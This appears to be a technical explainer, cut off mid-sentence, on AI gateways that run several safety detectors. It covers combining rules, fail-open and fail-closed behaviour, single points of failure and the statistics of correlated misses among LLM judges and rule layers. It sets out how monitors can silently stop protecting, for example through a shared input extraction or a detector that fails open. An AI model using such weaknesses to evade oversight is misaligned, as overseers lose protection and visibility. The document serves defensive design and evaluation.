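# Single points of failure in gateways that combine several AI safety detectors

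## What is a gateway that combines safety detectors?

An AI gateway is a service that sits between an organisation's applications and the AI models they use. The applications send each request to the gateway, which forwards it to a model from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic and returns the reply. Much of a gateway's work is routing requests, limiting how many each user can send, storing answers for reuse and keeping logs. Because every request and reply passes through the gateway, it is also an obvious place to check them for harm, and many gateways now do that with several detectors at once.

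A detector is any component that judges a request, a reply or a model's proposed action. Vendors mostly call it a "guardrail" or "guard". It returns a verdict, such as allow or block. A gateway with several detectors needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one decision. The products below mostly use the simplest, the any-flag rule, under which the gateway blocks if at least one detector returns a block verdict. The detectors and other safeguards that work together in a deployment form its stack.

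### Why the checks sit in one place

Model providers build different safeguards into their models, so switching an application to another provider also changes its safety policy, perhaps unintentionally. In *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, the post that announced content checks in Cloudflare's gateway, Liao gives this as a main reason for checking at the gateway. The gateway applies the same layer of moderation whichever model answers, and keeps one set of logs of what users sent and what the models replied. Developers turn the checks on in the gateway's settings instead of writing code in each application to call a moderation tool and act on its result.

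Large organisations have a further reason to use a gateway. Their departments run chatbots, coding tools and analysis agents on different models, and the teams that build them often put features before security. In *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*, Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026) therefore argue for a single point of enforcement, modelled on the web application firewalls that already screen ordinary web traffic. They all work for NeuralTrust, which sells such a product, but the setup instructions show its practical appeal. An operator who already runs a gateway adds one detector to it, and according to NeuralTrust's *LiteLLM*, this covers every application already pointing at the gateway, without changes to the applications.

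A central policy can apply different checks to different users. AI Security Gateway's *Guardrail Providers* describes a setup in which one detector screens all users and a second, for personal data, screens only the finance team. But any change to the shared part of the policy, including a mistaken one, takes effect everywhere at once.

### One request, from arrival to reply

Suppose an employee types a question into a company's internal assistant. The assistant sends it to the gateway, and the following happens.

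1. The gateway establishes who is calling and whether the caller is within the set limits. In Traefik Hub, the gateway described in Traefik Labs' *From Regex to GPU* (2026), this step can include an estimate of how many tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) the request contains. If the estimate exceeds the caller's remaining quota, the gateway refuses the request before any detector runs.
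2. The gateway picks out the text to check and sends it to the input detectors. What it picks out varies. According to Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, the detectors there receive only the text of the latest user message, without earlier turns of the conversation, the operator's standing instructions, tool calls or images.
3. If no input detector returns a block verdict, the gateway forwards the request to the model.
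4. The model's reply goes through the output detectors, which may look for things that no input check could find, such as invented facts. A detector that judges whole replies needs the whole reply, so the gateway has to hold it back. Traefik Labs' *Parallel LLM Guard* warns that users no longer see the answer appear as the model writes it.
5. The assistant receives the answer, or else a refusal. On Databricks the refusal is an error code together with the name of the detector that triggered it. Traefik also returns an error code by default but lets operators substitute an ordinary message, because an automated agent may take an error code to mean that the whole service has broken down.

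In an example from Liao, a user writes a prompt meant for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, asking for help stealing company data undetected. Cloudflare's gateway first passes the prompt to Llama Guard, a Meta model that sorts text into hazard categories, and Llama Guard marks it unsafe under "Non-Violent Crimes". The operator has set that category to block (the other options are to flag or to ignore), so the gateway returns a short refusal. OpenAI never receives the prompt, so there is no charge for an answer.

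Checks can also run at other moments. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* lists four options: before the model call, after it, during it, and on the logs only. A check during the call saves time because the detector and the model run in parallel, and it can still block the reply because the gateway withholds it until the detector has finished. It is less suited to removing a credit card number from the prompt because, as LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* explains, the prompt may already have been sent when the edit is made. A check on the logs records what a detector would have decided but never blocks anything.

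Agents use tools to act on files, databases or websites, so a gateway has more to check than prompts and replies. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a design for systems of several agents, also intercepts each tool call before it runs and each tool result before the agent reads it. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues give the gateway a similar role. They note that it can stand in front of the application, facing the user, or run as a small companion process beside each service, instead of standing between the application and the model. Running it beside each service gives up some central control so that each service keeps more control of its own.

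### What a detector is, and what it returns

The simplest detector is a rule layer, a set of fixed patterns with no learned model. It can detect the format of a credit card number or a command that deletes a database, and it always gives the same verdict on the same text. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tests a rule layer of 174 patterns on the actions of agents. A trained classifier has learned its categories from examples. Some classifiers are small programs that recognise names and addresses, and others, like Llama Guard, are language models trained specifically for classification. An LLM judge is a general language model that is given a written policy and decides whether a text violates it. All of Databricks' built-in detectors are LLM judges, and customers can add their own by writing a prompt.

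A fourth kind of detector, the probe, reads the activations of the model that is answering, which are the numbers the model computes while producing a reply. Probes need little extra computation, but they are poorly suited to a gateway. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out that a probe is specific to one model and can run only after that model has started processing the prompt. A gateway in front of several providers' models has no access to their activations, so its detectors are usually rules, classifiers and judges.

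A detector's verdict usually includes more than a yes or no. In AI Security Gateway, it comes with a confidence figure, the categories of violation and a written rationale. Fiddler, one of the outside services that this gateway can call, scores each text from 0 to 1 on eleven dimensions, and any score above a threshold (0.5 unless the operator changes it) counts as a violation. The any-flag rule therefore applies within a single detector, before the gateway combines verdicts. Databricks' judges return a true-or-false flag and a confidence value, but the gateway acts only on the flag, so a violation rated at 0.2 blocks the request just as one rated at 0.99 does.

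Some detectors use finer grades. Yang's rule layer and judges choose among allow, warn, block and review, where review sends the case to a person. Conduct Guard, one of the many outside detectors that LiteLLM can connect to, returns block, approval, warning or advisory. The first two stop the request, and the other two let it through and leave a note in the log. Somebody has to decide which grades count as stopping a request before any rule can combine the detectors' verdicts. A review verdict protects nobody if no person is there to review the case, so Yang reports every result twice, once with review as a catch and once with review as a miss.

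### Serial and parallel checking

A gateway can run its detectors one after another or all at once. agentgateway's *Multi-layered guardrails* shows a serial setup that runs a pattern check for personal data, then OpenAI's moderation classifier, then the operator's custom service. In this order, a check that needs little compute can reject a request before one that needs more runs. However, the delays add up. If three detectors take 30, 100 and 200 milliseconds, a request that passes all of them waits 330 milliseconds in series, compared with 200 in parallel, the time of the slowest detector.

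AI Security Gateway runs all of its outside detectors in parallel. Databricks does the same with its blocking detectors, and allows three before the model call and three after. Traefik Labs recommends running pattern checks first, then the slower language models in parallel. In both Traefik's and Databricks' designs, the gateway rejects a request as soon as one detector blocks it. A harmless request can proceed only after every detector has cleared it.

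Under the any-flag rule, the order of the detectors does not affect the decision as long as they only classify the text. Order can matter when a detector rewrites the text, for example by replacing names with placeholders, because later detectors receive the altered version. Databricks avoids this problem by running its rewriting detector after all the blocking detectors have passed the request.

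When one detector blocks a request, Traefik's gateway cancels the checks still in progress, so the operator may never learn whether the other detectors would have caught it too. Ordinary production logs from such a gateway are therefore poor evidence of how much each detector contributes.

### How several verdicts become one decision

Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Firewall*, state the any-flag rule in its pure form. Their system runs four checks: on the purpose of a request, on any authority the user claims, on escalation over the course of the conversation, and on the reply. The system blocks as soon as any check returns its danger verdict, and it allows only if every check returns its safe one. For $n$ detectors, with $B_i$ standing for "detector $i$ returns a block verdict":

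$$\text{block} = B_1 \lor B_2 \lor \dots \lor B_n$$

Guida and colleagues reject averaging the detectors' scores because a harmful conversation may trigger only one of the checks. If one detector scores a request at 0.9 and three others score it at 0.1, the average is 0.3, and a threshold of 0.5 lets the request through. The combining rule matters less to them than having each check give a clear categorical verdict that can be justified on its own. That seems right, because the rule is only as reliable as the least reliable verdict that can trigger it.

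AI Security Gateway documents the same rule, that any single block verdict blocks the request. Traefik's parallel checks also follow it, although the company's announcement suggests otherwise. Traefik Labs (2026) told the press that operators could class each detector as critical, so that its failure blocks the request, or as optional, so that the gateway only logs the failure. In its engineering post on the same release, the company denies that this distinction exists, and its documentation lists no setting for it. The documentation does include a "trace" condition alongside the "block" condition, apparently for recording matches without acting on them. Databricks and AI Security Gateway have similar log-only modes. A detector in such a mode is part of the stack but doesn't affect whether the gateway blocks a request.

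A miss is a harmful item that a detector lets through, and a joint miss is one that every detector in the stack lets through. A false block is a harmless request that the gateway stops. Under the any-flag rule, a harmful item gets past the gateway only when there is a joint miss, but one mistaken detector is enough to cause a false block. Yang describes this as misses combining by "and" and false alarms by "or".

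For example, out of ten harmful requests, detector A might miss numbers 1 to 4 and detector B numbers 3 to 6, so only 3 and 4 get past both. Out of ten harmless requests, A might wrongly flag number 1 and B number 2. The gateway then blocks both, although each detector judged nine of the ten correctly. Adding a third detector may reduce the joint misses and may add false blocks, but it cannot do the reverse. How much the joint misses fall depends on whether the detectors miss the same requests, which the gateway's blocking rule does not affect.

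The formula also works only if every detector returns a result. If one crashes or takes too long, the gateway can fail open, letting the request through without that check, or fail closed, blocking the request. AI Security Gateway fails open by default, while Databricks fails closed.

### Where a single point of failure can sit

A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone stops the service or removes its protection. Users report an outage within minutes, but a gateway that has lost its protection keeps answering requests with no visible sign of a problem, so the two failures need different monitoring. The single point of failure can be the gateway service, a dependency that several detectors share, one detector that makes nearly all the detections, or the rule that combines the detectors' verdicts.

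The gateway service is the easiest single point of failure to recognise. If it stops, every application behind it loses access to its models, even if the detectors still work. The cause can be mundane, and Traefik Labs' *What's new in Traefik Hub?* (2026) reports that the gateway stops when its access token from the vendor expires, after thirty days of warnings in the log. If someone takes control of the gateway or bypasses it, the service keeps running but no longer provides protection.

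A shared dependency is harder to spot because a list of detectors does not reveal it. All four of Guida and colleagues' checks run on the same small language model. At launch, Cloudflare's gateway used a single version of Llama Guard for every hazard category. Databricks advises customers to send all checks of one type to a single judge, which consolidates the logs but makes all those checks depend on that judge. A judge set up by a customer runs with its owner's permissions, and its checks fail if the owner loses access to the underlying model. Because Databricks fails closed, a routine change to one employee's account could in principle block every application that relies on the check, though customers can configure a backup model for some kinds of error.

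Detectors can also share their input. Every judge on Databricks' gateway receives the same extracted message, so none of them can detect harm in an earlier turn, however many there are. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) describes a version of the problem that appears over time. A software update moves some text into a new field, and the detector, though still configured and running, no longer receives what it was supposed to judge, so a stronger detector would not help.

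Overall results for a gateway can't show whether it depends almost entirely on one detector. Suppose that, out of 100 harmful requests, detector A catches 95, while B and C together catch 70, all of them among A's 95. The three detectors together catch 95, the same number as A alone. B and C look like useful reserves as long as A works. If A fails open, however, the number of harmful requests that pass rises from 5 to 30, and a new version of A that performs worse could also let more through.

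The rule that combines verdicts is software and configuration, so it can break. Traefik's example settings recognise a block by searching the detector's reply for a word such as "unsafe". If an update to the detector changed that word, the gateway would forward content that the detector had flagged as harmful. The opposite failure can occur even when the any-flag rule works as intended, because a single detector with an overly strict policy can block every request. AI Security Gateway's troubleshooting guide has an entry for when all requests are blocked, and the first check it lists is whether a detector's policy is too aggressive.

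## How do the error rates of several detectors combine?

Misses and false blocks have to be calculated separately. The any-flag rule reduces misses and adds false blocks, but only the increase in false blocks is easy to predict.

### Joint misses of two detectors

Let $M_1$ equal 1 when the first detector misses a randomly chosen harmful request and 0 when it catches it, and define $M_2$ the same way for a second detector that checks the same request. The averages of $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the detectors' miss rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$. The product $M_1M_2$ equals 1 only when both detectors miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so the joint miss rate is $p_1p_2$ plus the covariance of $M_1$ and $M_2$.

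The miss correlation φ is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A variable that takes only the values 0 and 1, with average $p$, has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Therefore

$$P_{\text{joint}} = p_1p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of harmful requests, and φ is the correlation between their misses. If φ is 0, 1% of harmful requests get past both detectors. If φ is 1, 10% do. Yang measured a median φ of 0.43 between pairs of LLM judges, counting review verdicts as misses. At that value, about 4.9% get past both (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.43 × 0.1 × 0.9).

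Of 1,000 harmful requests, the first detector alone lets 100 through. The second catches 90 of those at φ = 0, about 51 at φ = 0.43 and none at φ = 1. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) use the same formula in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* for defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safety training), and point out that positive correlation shrinks the benefit of a second detector without removing it. But multiplying the two miss rates would give an estimate of 10 joint misses, compared with about 49 at φ = 0.43.

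The joint miss rate can never exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, because every joint miss is also a miss by the better detector. This also limits φ, which can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. For $p_1 \le p_2$ the largest possible value is

$$\varphi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}$$

If one detector misses 5% and the other 20%, the maximum φ is 0.46. A φ of 0.43, which looks moderate, then gives a joint miss rate of 4.7%, so the weaker detector catches almost nothing that the stronger one misses. Yang therefore reports φ both as a raw value and as a fraction of its maximum.

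Yang also converts joint miss rates into a number of equivalent independent layers. If $g$ is the geometric mean of the detectors' miss rates, then

$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

Two detectors with 10% miss rates count as 2 layers when their misses are uncorrelated (φ = 0), 1.3 layers at φ = 0.43, and 1 layer when their misses are perfectly correlated (φ = 1). When the miss rates differ, the lowest possible count is above 1, so the count is hard to interpret unless that minimum is reported with it.

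With three detectors, the pairwise correlations no longer determine how often all three miss together. If each detector misses 10% and every pair has a correlation of φ = 0.43, that rate could be anything from 0 to 4.9%, so an operator has to count the triple misses directly.

The formula for two detectors also assumes that both judge the same text, so it does not hold if one of them rewrites the request first. Alotaibi and Ahmed add that researchers often attack each defence separately, with prompts tuned to it, and then correlate the results. This correlation shows whether the same harmful aims can be achieved against both defences, but it can't be used in the formula because the defences never received the same prompt.

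### False blocks under the any-flag rule

If detector $i$ flags a fraction $f_i$ of harmless requests, it passes the remaining $1-f_i$. When the detectors make these mistakes independently, the combined false-block rate is

$$F = 1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_n)$$

If three detectors have false-block rates of 1%, 2% and 3% and their errors are independent, the combined false-block rate is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 5.9%. Without independence, the rate is at least 3%, because the gateway blocks everything the third detector flags, and at most 6%, which it reaches if no two detectors ever flag the same harmless request. Overlap lowers the rate, because two mistaken flags on one request cause only one false block. The correlation between false flags differs from φ, and an operator has to measure it on harmless traffic.

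Most real traffic is harmless, so a false positive rate of 5.9% can make most of the gateway's blocks wrong. Suppose 0.1% of a million requests are harmful. The gateway then blocks about 58,800 of the 999,000 harmless requests. Even if it catches all 1,000 harmful requests, fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct. If the three detectors' mistakes overlapped completely, it would still block about 30,000 harmless requests, and about 3% of its blocks would be correct.

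The same detectors, with the same error rates, look much better on a test set in which half the requests are harmful, where about 94% of blocks would be correct. When only 0.1% of traffic is harmful, the combined false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the blocks to be correct, or roughly 0.03% for each of three detectors.

### Voting instead of any-flag

A gateway could require several detectors to agree. Under a k-of-n rule, it blocks when at least $k$ of its $n$ detectors flag the request. The any-flag rule is 1-of-n, and a majority of three is 2-of-3. Safety engineers use the same idea under the name MooN, "M out of N", and *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) develops general failure formulas for such systems, including an allowance for failures with a common cause. If all detectors have the same false-block rate $f$ and err independently, the combined rate is

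$$F_{k,n} = \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j} f^j(1-f)^{n-j}$$

The gateway misses a harmful request when at least $n-k+1$ detectors miss it, so the same sum gives the miss rate, with $p$ in place of $f$ and $n-k+1$ in place of $k$. When the rates differ between detectors, one calculates the probability of each combination separately and adds them up. For a 2-of-3 gateway, the false-block rate is $f_1f_2+f_1f_3+f_2f_3-2f_1f_2f_3$.

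The table shows the results of applying three rules to the million requests above. The detectors have false-block rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, and each has a miss rate of 10%. The ranges show what is possible if the detectors are not independent.

| Rule | Harmful let through, of 1,000 (independent) | Possible range | Harmless blocked, of 999,000 (independent) | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-flag (1-of-3) | 1 | 0 to 100 | 58,847 | 29,970 to 59,940 |
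| Majority (2-of-3) | 28 | 0 to 150 | 1,087 | 0 to 29,970 |
| Unanimous (3-of-3) | 271 | 100 to 300 | 6 | 0 to 9,990 |

If the detectors are independent, a majority vote looks like a good tradeoff. It cuts false blocks by a factor of 54, and almost half of the remaining blocks are correct, but it lets through 28 harmful requests instead of 1.

The ranges make the trade-off less certain. Under the any-flag rule, testing each detector separately gives the number of false blocks to within a factor of two, but gives very little information about how many harmful requests all three detectors miss. Under a majority vote, separate tests don't give a close estimate of either false blocks or misses. The vote could let through 150 harmful requests, more than any one detector would alone, if every harmful request that gets past any detector gets past exactly two of the three.

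Voting also requires detectors that look for the same thing. If one looks for personal data, another for violence and a third for malicious code, only the first may flag a leaked medical record, and a majority vote would then let it through. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, observe that voting is comparatively rare in security. They consider it useful for decisions about trust, where the designer can raise or lower the required majority.

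### The cost of stricter thresholds

An operator can instead keep the any-flag rule and raise the score each detector requires before it flags a request. This reduces false blocks, but each detector then misses more harmful requests. The size of the increase depends on how well the detector's scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

Suppose that a detector's scores for harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width, and that its threshold gives a 2% false-block rate and a 10% miss rate. The operator adds a second detector of the same quality but wants to keep total false blocks at 2%. If the detectors' false flags are independent, each can now flag only about 1% of harmless requests. The stricter threshold raises each detector's miss rate from 10% to 15.6%.

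The pair's joint miss rate is then 2.4% if the misses are independent. If they are correlated at φ = 0.43, it is 8.1%, compared with 10% for the original detector alone. Above a φ of about 0.57, the pair misses more than the original detector did. These figures depend on the assumed curves, and the operator would need to tighten the thresholds less if the detectors' false flags overlapped. Still, when a comparison adds a detector without changing any thresholds, some of the extra catches it attributes to the new detector come from allowing more false blocks.

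### Why separately built detectors fail together

Software engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and a vote decides the output. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA report, showed why working separately does not ensure this.

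They imagined the whole population of programs that programmers might write for a task. Let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of those programs that fail on input $x$. Two programs drawn independently from the population both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. If $p$ is the average of $\theta$ over all inputs, then the average of its square is

$$P_{\text{joint}} = p^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

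The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their programmers never spoke to each other. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins tossed under one of two conditions. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of tails under the first condition and a 0.6 chance under the second. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

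Detectors can behave the same way, with a much larger effect. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 harmful requests are easy, and each detector misses 1 in 30 of them. The other 100 are hard, perhaps because the harm is only implied, and each detector misses 7 in 10. Each detector therefore misses 30 easy requests and 70 hard ones, or 10% overall. If two detectors err independently within each group, both miss the same 1 easy request and 49 hard ones, or 5% overall, which gives a φ of 0.44. That is about the correlation between Yang's judges, even though these detectors share no code, training data or supplier.

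Each additional detector helps less. In this example, three detectors under the any-flag rule miss 34 requests and four miss 24. If their errors were independent, three would be expected to miss only 1. A majority vote does worse, letting through 81 harmful requests with three detectors and 84 with five. Most detectors miss most of the hard requests, so adding voters makes it more likely that the majority is wrong on them. Eckhardt and Lee proved that adding software versions can worsen a majority vote in this way when some inputs cause more than half of the population of versions to fail.

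They had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they used distributions they considered plausible. Under one of these, a vote among five versions reduced the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude. If the versions had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than five orders of magnitude.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson supplied evidence from actual programs. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested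 reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs, so a common teacher or classroom does not explain the shared failures.

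Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. The programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first failed on every input where the second did, but φ for these failures alone is about 0.40, because that is the maximum for two rates so far apart.

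Knight and Leveson tested only one small application. They concluded that systems combining several versions of a program may be less reliable than the independence calculation suggests, but not that the extra versions are useless. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. One possible explanation they give is that testing removes the unusual mistakes first and leaves the ones that many people make. If so, putting every detector through the same acceptance test would lower each detector's miss rate, but the remaining misses would be no less likely to coincide with another detector's.

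### Choosing detectors with different weaknesses

A detector's misses differ from the bugs in these programs because they include requests that its method could never recognise, even in flawless software. Littlewood and Strigini dealt with this in their work on intrusion detectors, which watch a network for attacks and often work under an any-flag rule. They argue that probability applies even to deliberate attacks, because the defender has to choose the detectors without knowing exactly what is coming, even if the attacker knows.

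Their version gives each detector its own difficulty function. Let $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$ be the chances that detectors A and B miss attack $x$, with averages $Q_A$ and $Q_B$. If the two err independently on any one particular attack, then over all attacks

$$P_{\text{joint}} = Q_AQ_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

When A and B come from the same population, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the covariance is a variance and cannot be negative, but it can be negative when they use different methods. Suppose half of all harmful requests are disguised commands and half are veiled threats. Detector A misses 2% of the commands and 18% of the threats, while detector B misses 18% of the commands and 2% of the threats. Each misses 10% overall, but together they miss only 0.36%, less than the 1% that independence predicts. If both had A's miss rates, they would jointly miss 1.64%.

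The two detectors with the lowest miss rates are therefore not always the best pair. Littlewood and Strigini call deliberately seeking complementary strengths "tailored diversity". They distinguish it from merely keeping the development teams apart, and from "forced diversity", which requires different methods without knowing where each will fail. Even forced diversity helps in theory. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions written with different methods and finds a lower probability that several fail at once.

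To use this, an operator needs miss rates for each category of harm, which overall averages conceal. Category figures also give a tighter guarantee. If a share $c_i$ of harmful requests falls into category $i$, then

$$P_{\text{joint}} \le \sum_i c_i \min(Q_{A|i},\,Q_{B|i})$$

where $Q_{A|i}$ is A's miss rate within that category. In the example with commands and threats, this limit is 2%, whereas the overall miss rates guarantee only 10%. It assumes nothing about independence, though it does depend on the mix of requests, which attackers can change.

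### Failures with a common cause

Difficult requests cause joint misses, and so do shared dependencies, such as a common underlying model. Nuclear engineers have long modelled such shared failures in redundant safety equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) defines common-cause events as failures of two or more components, at or near the same time, as a direct result of a shared cause. The components may be linked by shared equipment or inputs, by a shared location, or by people, for instance when one maintenance procedure introduces the same error in all of them. On a gateway, LLM judges would be linked by people if one person wrote all their prompts.

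The simplest model uses a single number, the beta factor, for the fraction β of a component's failures that come from the shared cause. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a reliability-software manual, explains, the model assumes that every component in the group fails when that cause occurs. PTC's version ignores coincidences among the remaining, independent failures. If one keeps them, $n$ detectors with miss rate $p$ have a joint miss rate of approximately

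$$P_{\text{joint}} \approx \beta p + \bigl((1-\beta)p\bigr)^n$$

With $p$ at 10%, a β of 0.46 gives two detectors a joint miss rate of 4.9%, the same as a φ of 0.43. A third detector lowers the rate only to 4.6%, and adding more can't lower it below βp, which is also 4.6%. In the example with easy and hard requests, a third detector lowered the rate from 5% to 3.4%. So two pairs of detectors can have almost the same φ even though a third detector would help one pair much more than the other.

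The all-or-nothing assumption fits a fault in the gateway's text extraction, which hides the same words from every detector. It fits two judges built on the same model less well, because different prompts can lead them to different verdicts. Where the assumption holds, the operator has to repair or duplicate the shared part to get the combined error rate below βp, since another detector that depends on that part would fail too.

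## Do different detectors miss the same harmful requests?

Researchers run detectors on the same labelled items and count the harmful ones that more than one detector misses. LLM judges share many of their misses, even when competing companies trained their underlying models. A rule layer shares far fewer misses with the judges, at least for the kinds of harm its rules cover. These results come from fixed test sets, in which nobody changes the harmful items to get past the detectors.

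### A test on agents' actions

Yang tested a stack much like one a gateway might run. The test set has 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as shell commands. According to the labels, a detector should block 560 of them, allow 379 and warn about the other 180. The miss rates cover only the 560 actions that should be blocked.

The actions come from three collections. The rule layer's developers tuned its rules on the first collection and wrote the second after releasing an early version of them. The third covers cloud services, databases and other areas outside the rules' intended scope.

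Five detectors judged every action. One was the layer of 174 pattern rules, and the other four were LLM judges built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Yang hid the written description of each action from the judges because it often identified the threat. In a side test, a judge built on a DeepSeek model missed five harmful actions in the third collection without the descriptions and none with them.

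Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions (10.5%). They had 29 misses in common (5.2%), compared with about 6 (1.1%) expected if their misses were independent. The rule layer missed more actions than either judge, 75 (13.4%), but had only 7 misses in common with Opus (1.3%), close to the 8 expected if their misses were independent. Of the 59 actions that Opus missed, Haiku caught 30 and the rule layer caught 52. These figures count a referral to a human reviewer as a catch.

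The judges tend to miss the same harmful requests. The correlation φ between their misses ranges from 0.15 to 0.60 across all six pairs of judges and is statistically significant for every pair. For Haiku and Opus, it is 0.43. The rule layer's misses are not significantly correlated with those of any of the four judges, with φ between −0.04 and 0.04 (−0.02 for Opus). Yang compares the judges with the jailbreak defences that Alotaibi and Ahmed studied, which all wrap the same model and have correlations of 0.30 to 0.75.

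### How many layers a stack is worth

These figures are enough to work out Yang's count of equivalent independent layers, which the paper calls "multiplication-equivalent layers". For Haiku and Opus, the geometric mean of the miss rates is 0.1054 and the joint miss rate is 0.0518, so

$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln 0.0518}{\ln 0.1054} = \frac{-2.96}{-2.25} \approx 1.32$$

The second judge therefore adds about a third of an independent layer. For the rule layer and Opus, the joint miss rate is 0.0125 and the geometric mean of their individual miss rates, 0.134 and 0.105, is 0.119. The same calculation divides the logarithms of these two figures, −4.38 / −2.13, to give 2.06. This is slightly above 2 because the pair shared 7 misses instead of the expected 8, a difference that could easily be chance.

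The table gives the results for the rule layer and the three Claude judges. The last column shows what each stack would score if its misses overlapped as much as the individual miss rates allow.

| Stack | Joint misses expected if independent | Actual joint misses, of 560 | Equivalent layers | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku + Opus | 6 | 29 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Haiku + Sonnet | 10 | 43 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
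| Opus + Sonnet | 10 | 49 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Haiku + Opus + Sonnet | 1 | 26 | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| Rule layer + Haiku | 8 | 9 | 1.94 | 1.06 |
| Rule layer + Opus | 8 | 7 | 2.06 | 1.06 |
| Rule layer + Sonnet | 13 | 10 | 2.13 | 1.06 |

Adding Sonnet to Haiku and Opus lowers the joint misses only from 29 to 26. The results are similar if a referral counts as a miss, with any two of the four judges worth about 1.2 to 1.4 layers and the rule layer with one judge worth about 1.9 to 2.1. Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of the Claude models, which changed some individual miss rates considerably but left this pattern intact.

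A stack with a count near 2 can still miss many harmful requests. Two detectors that each miss half of all harmful requests, independently of each other, count as exactly 2 layers but let a quarter of those requests through. An operator deciding whether to add a detector also needs to know how many of the existing stack's misses it would catch.

### What an extra detector adds

The three Claude judges together let 26 harmful actions through. Adding the rule layer catches 22 of these. Adding GPT-5.5 as a fourth judge instead catches 21, but 8 of those are referrals to a human, so without a human reviewer it would stop only 13.

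Yang repeated the comparison for all four possible trios of judges, this time counting referrals as misses. The trios missed 98 actions in total, counting an action once for each trio that missed it. The rule layer caught 86 of these, while the judge left out of each trio caught 22.

A detector's miss rate when tested alone was a poor guide to how much it added to the combination. Yang added a pack of extra rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But with the pack, the rule layer still caught the same 86 of the 98 actions. Nearly all of the pack's new catches were in the third collection, and all four judges had already caught every one of those.

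A much cruder detector, a list of 50 patterns, missed 85.7% of the harmful actions on its own but caught 9 of the 98 that the trios let through. An operator therefore can't choose between two upgrades by comparing their separate test scores. The list is still no better an upgrade than a good rule layer, which caught nearly ten times as many. The cloud pack's zero is based on fewer than 20 newly caught actions, so other packs may well do better.

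A rise in φ after an update can mean that one detector has improved without helping the stack. In the third collection, the cloud pack raised φ between the rule layer and each judge, and lowered the equivalent layers for the rule layer and Haiku from 2.03 to 1.81. By both measures the combination looked worse, but the rule layer and Haiku still missed the same two actions together. The pack had only removed the rule layer's misses on actions that Haiku already caught, so the two shared misses made up a larger part of those that remained.

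### Judges from different vendors

Yang's data provide only weak evidence that using judges from different companies reduces shared misses. GPT-5.5 paired with a Claude judge is worth 1.40 to 1.57 layers, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for two Claude judges. However, GPT-5.5 referred far more harmful actions to a human than the other judges did, and the gap between the pairs halves when referrals count as misses. GPT-5.5's verdicts also came from an older run with no record of the exact model version or settings.

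The DeepSeek judge provided a cleaner comparison, on the 431 harmful actions in the second and third collections. It was worth 1.31 to 1.43 layers when paired with each of the other four judges, and 1.84 when paired with the rule layer. Yang therefore reports no advantage from mixing vendors among the pairs with complete records. The comparison covers only a few vendors and one prompt template, but it gives an operator little reason to count a second company's judge as a second independent check.

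Studies of other tasks also find shared errors across companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. In one benchmark, a Google model and a model from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of such questions, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. If that holds for detectors, replacing two judges with better ones could lower both miss rates but increase the share of remaining misses that the two have in common.

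Larger panels of judges run into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average φ of 0.39 between the errors of nine LLM judges. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation $\bar\varphi$ between $k$ judges into a number of independent votes:

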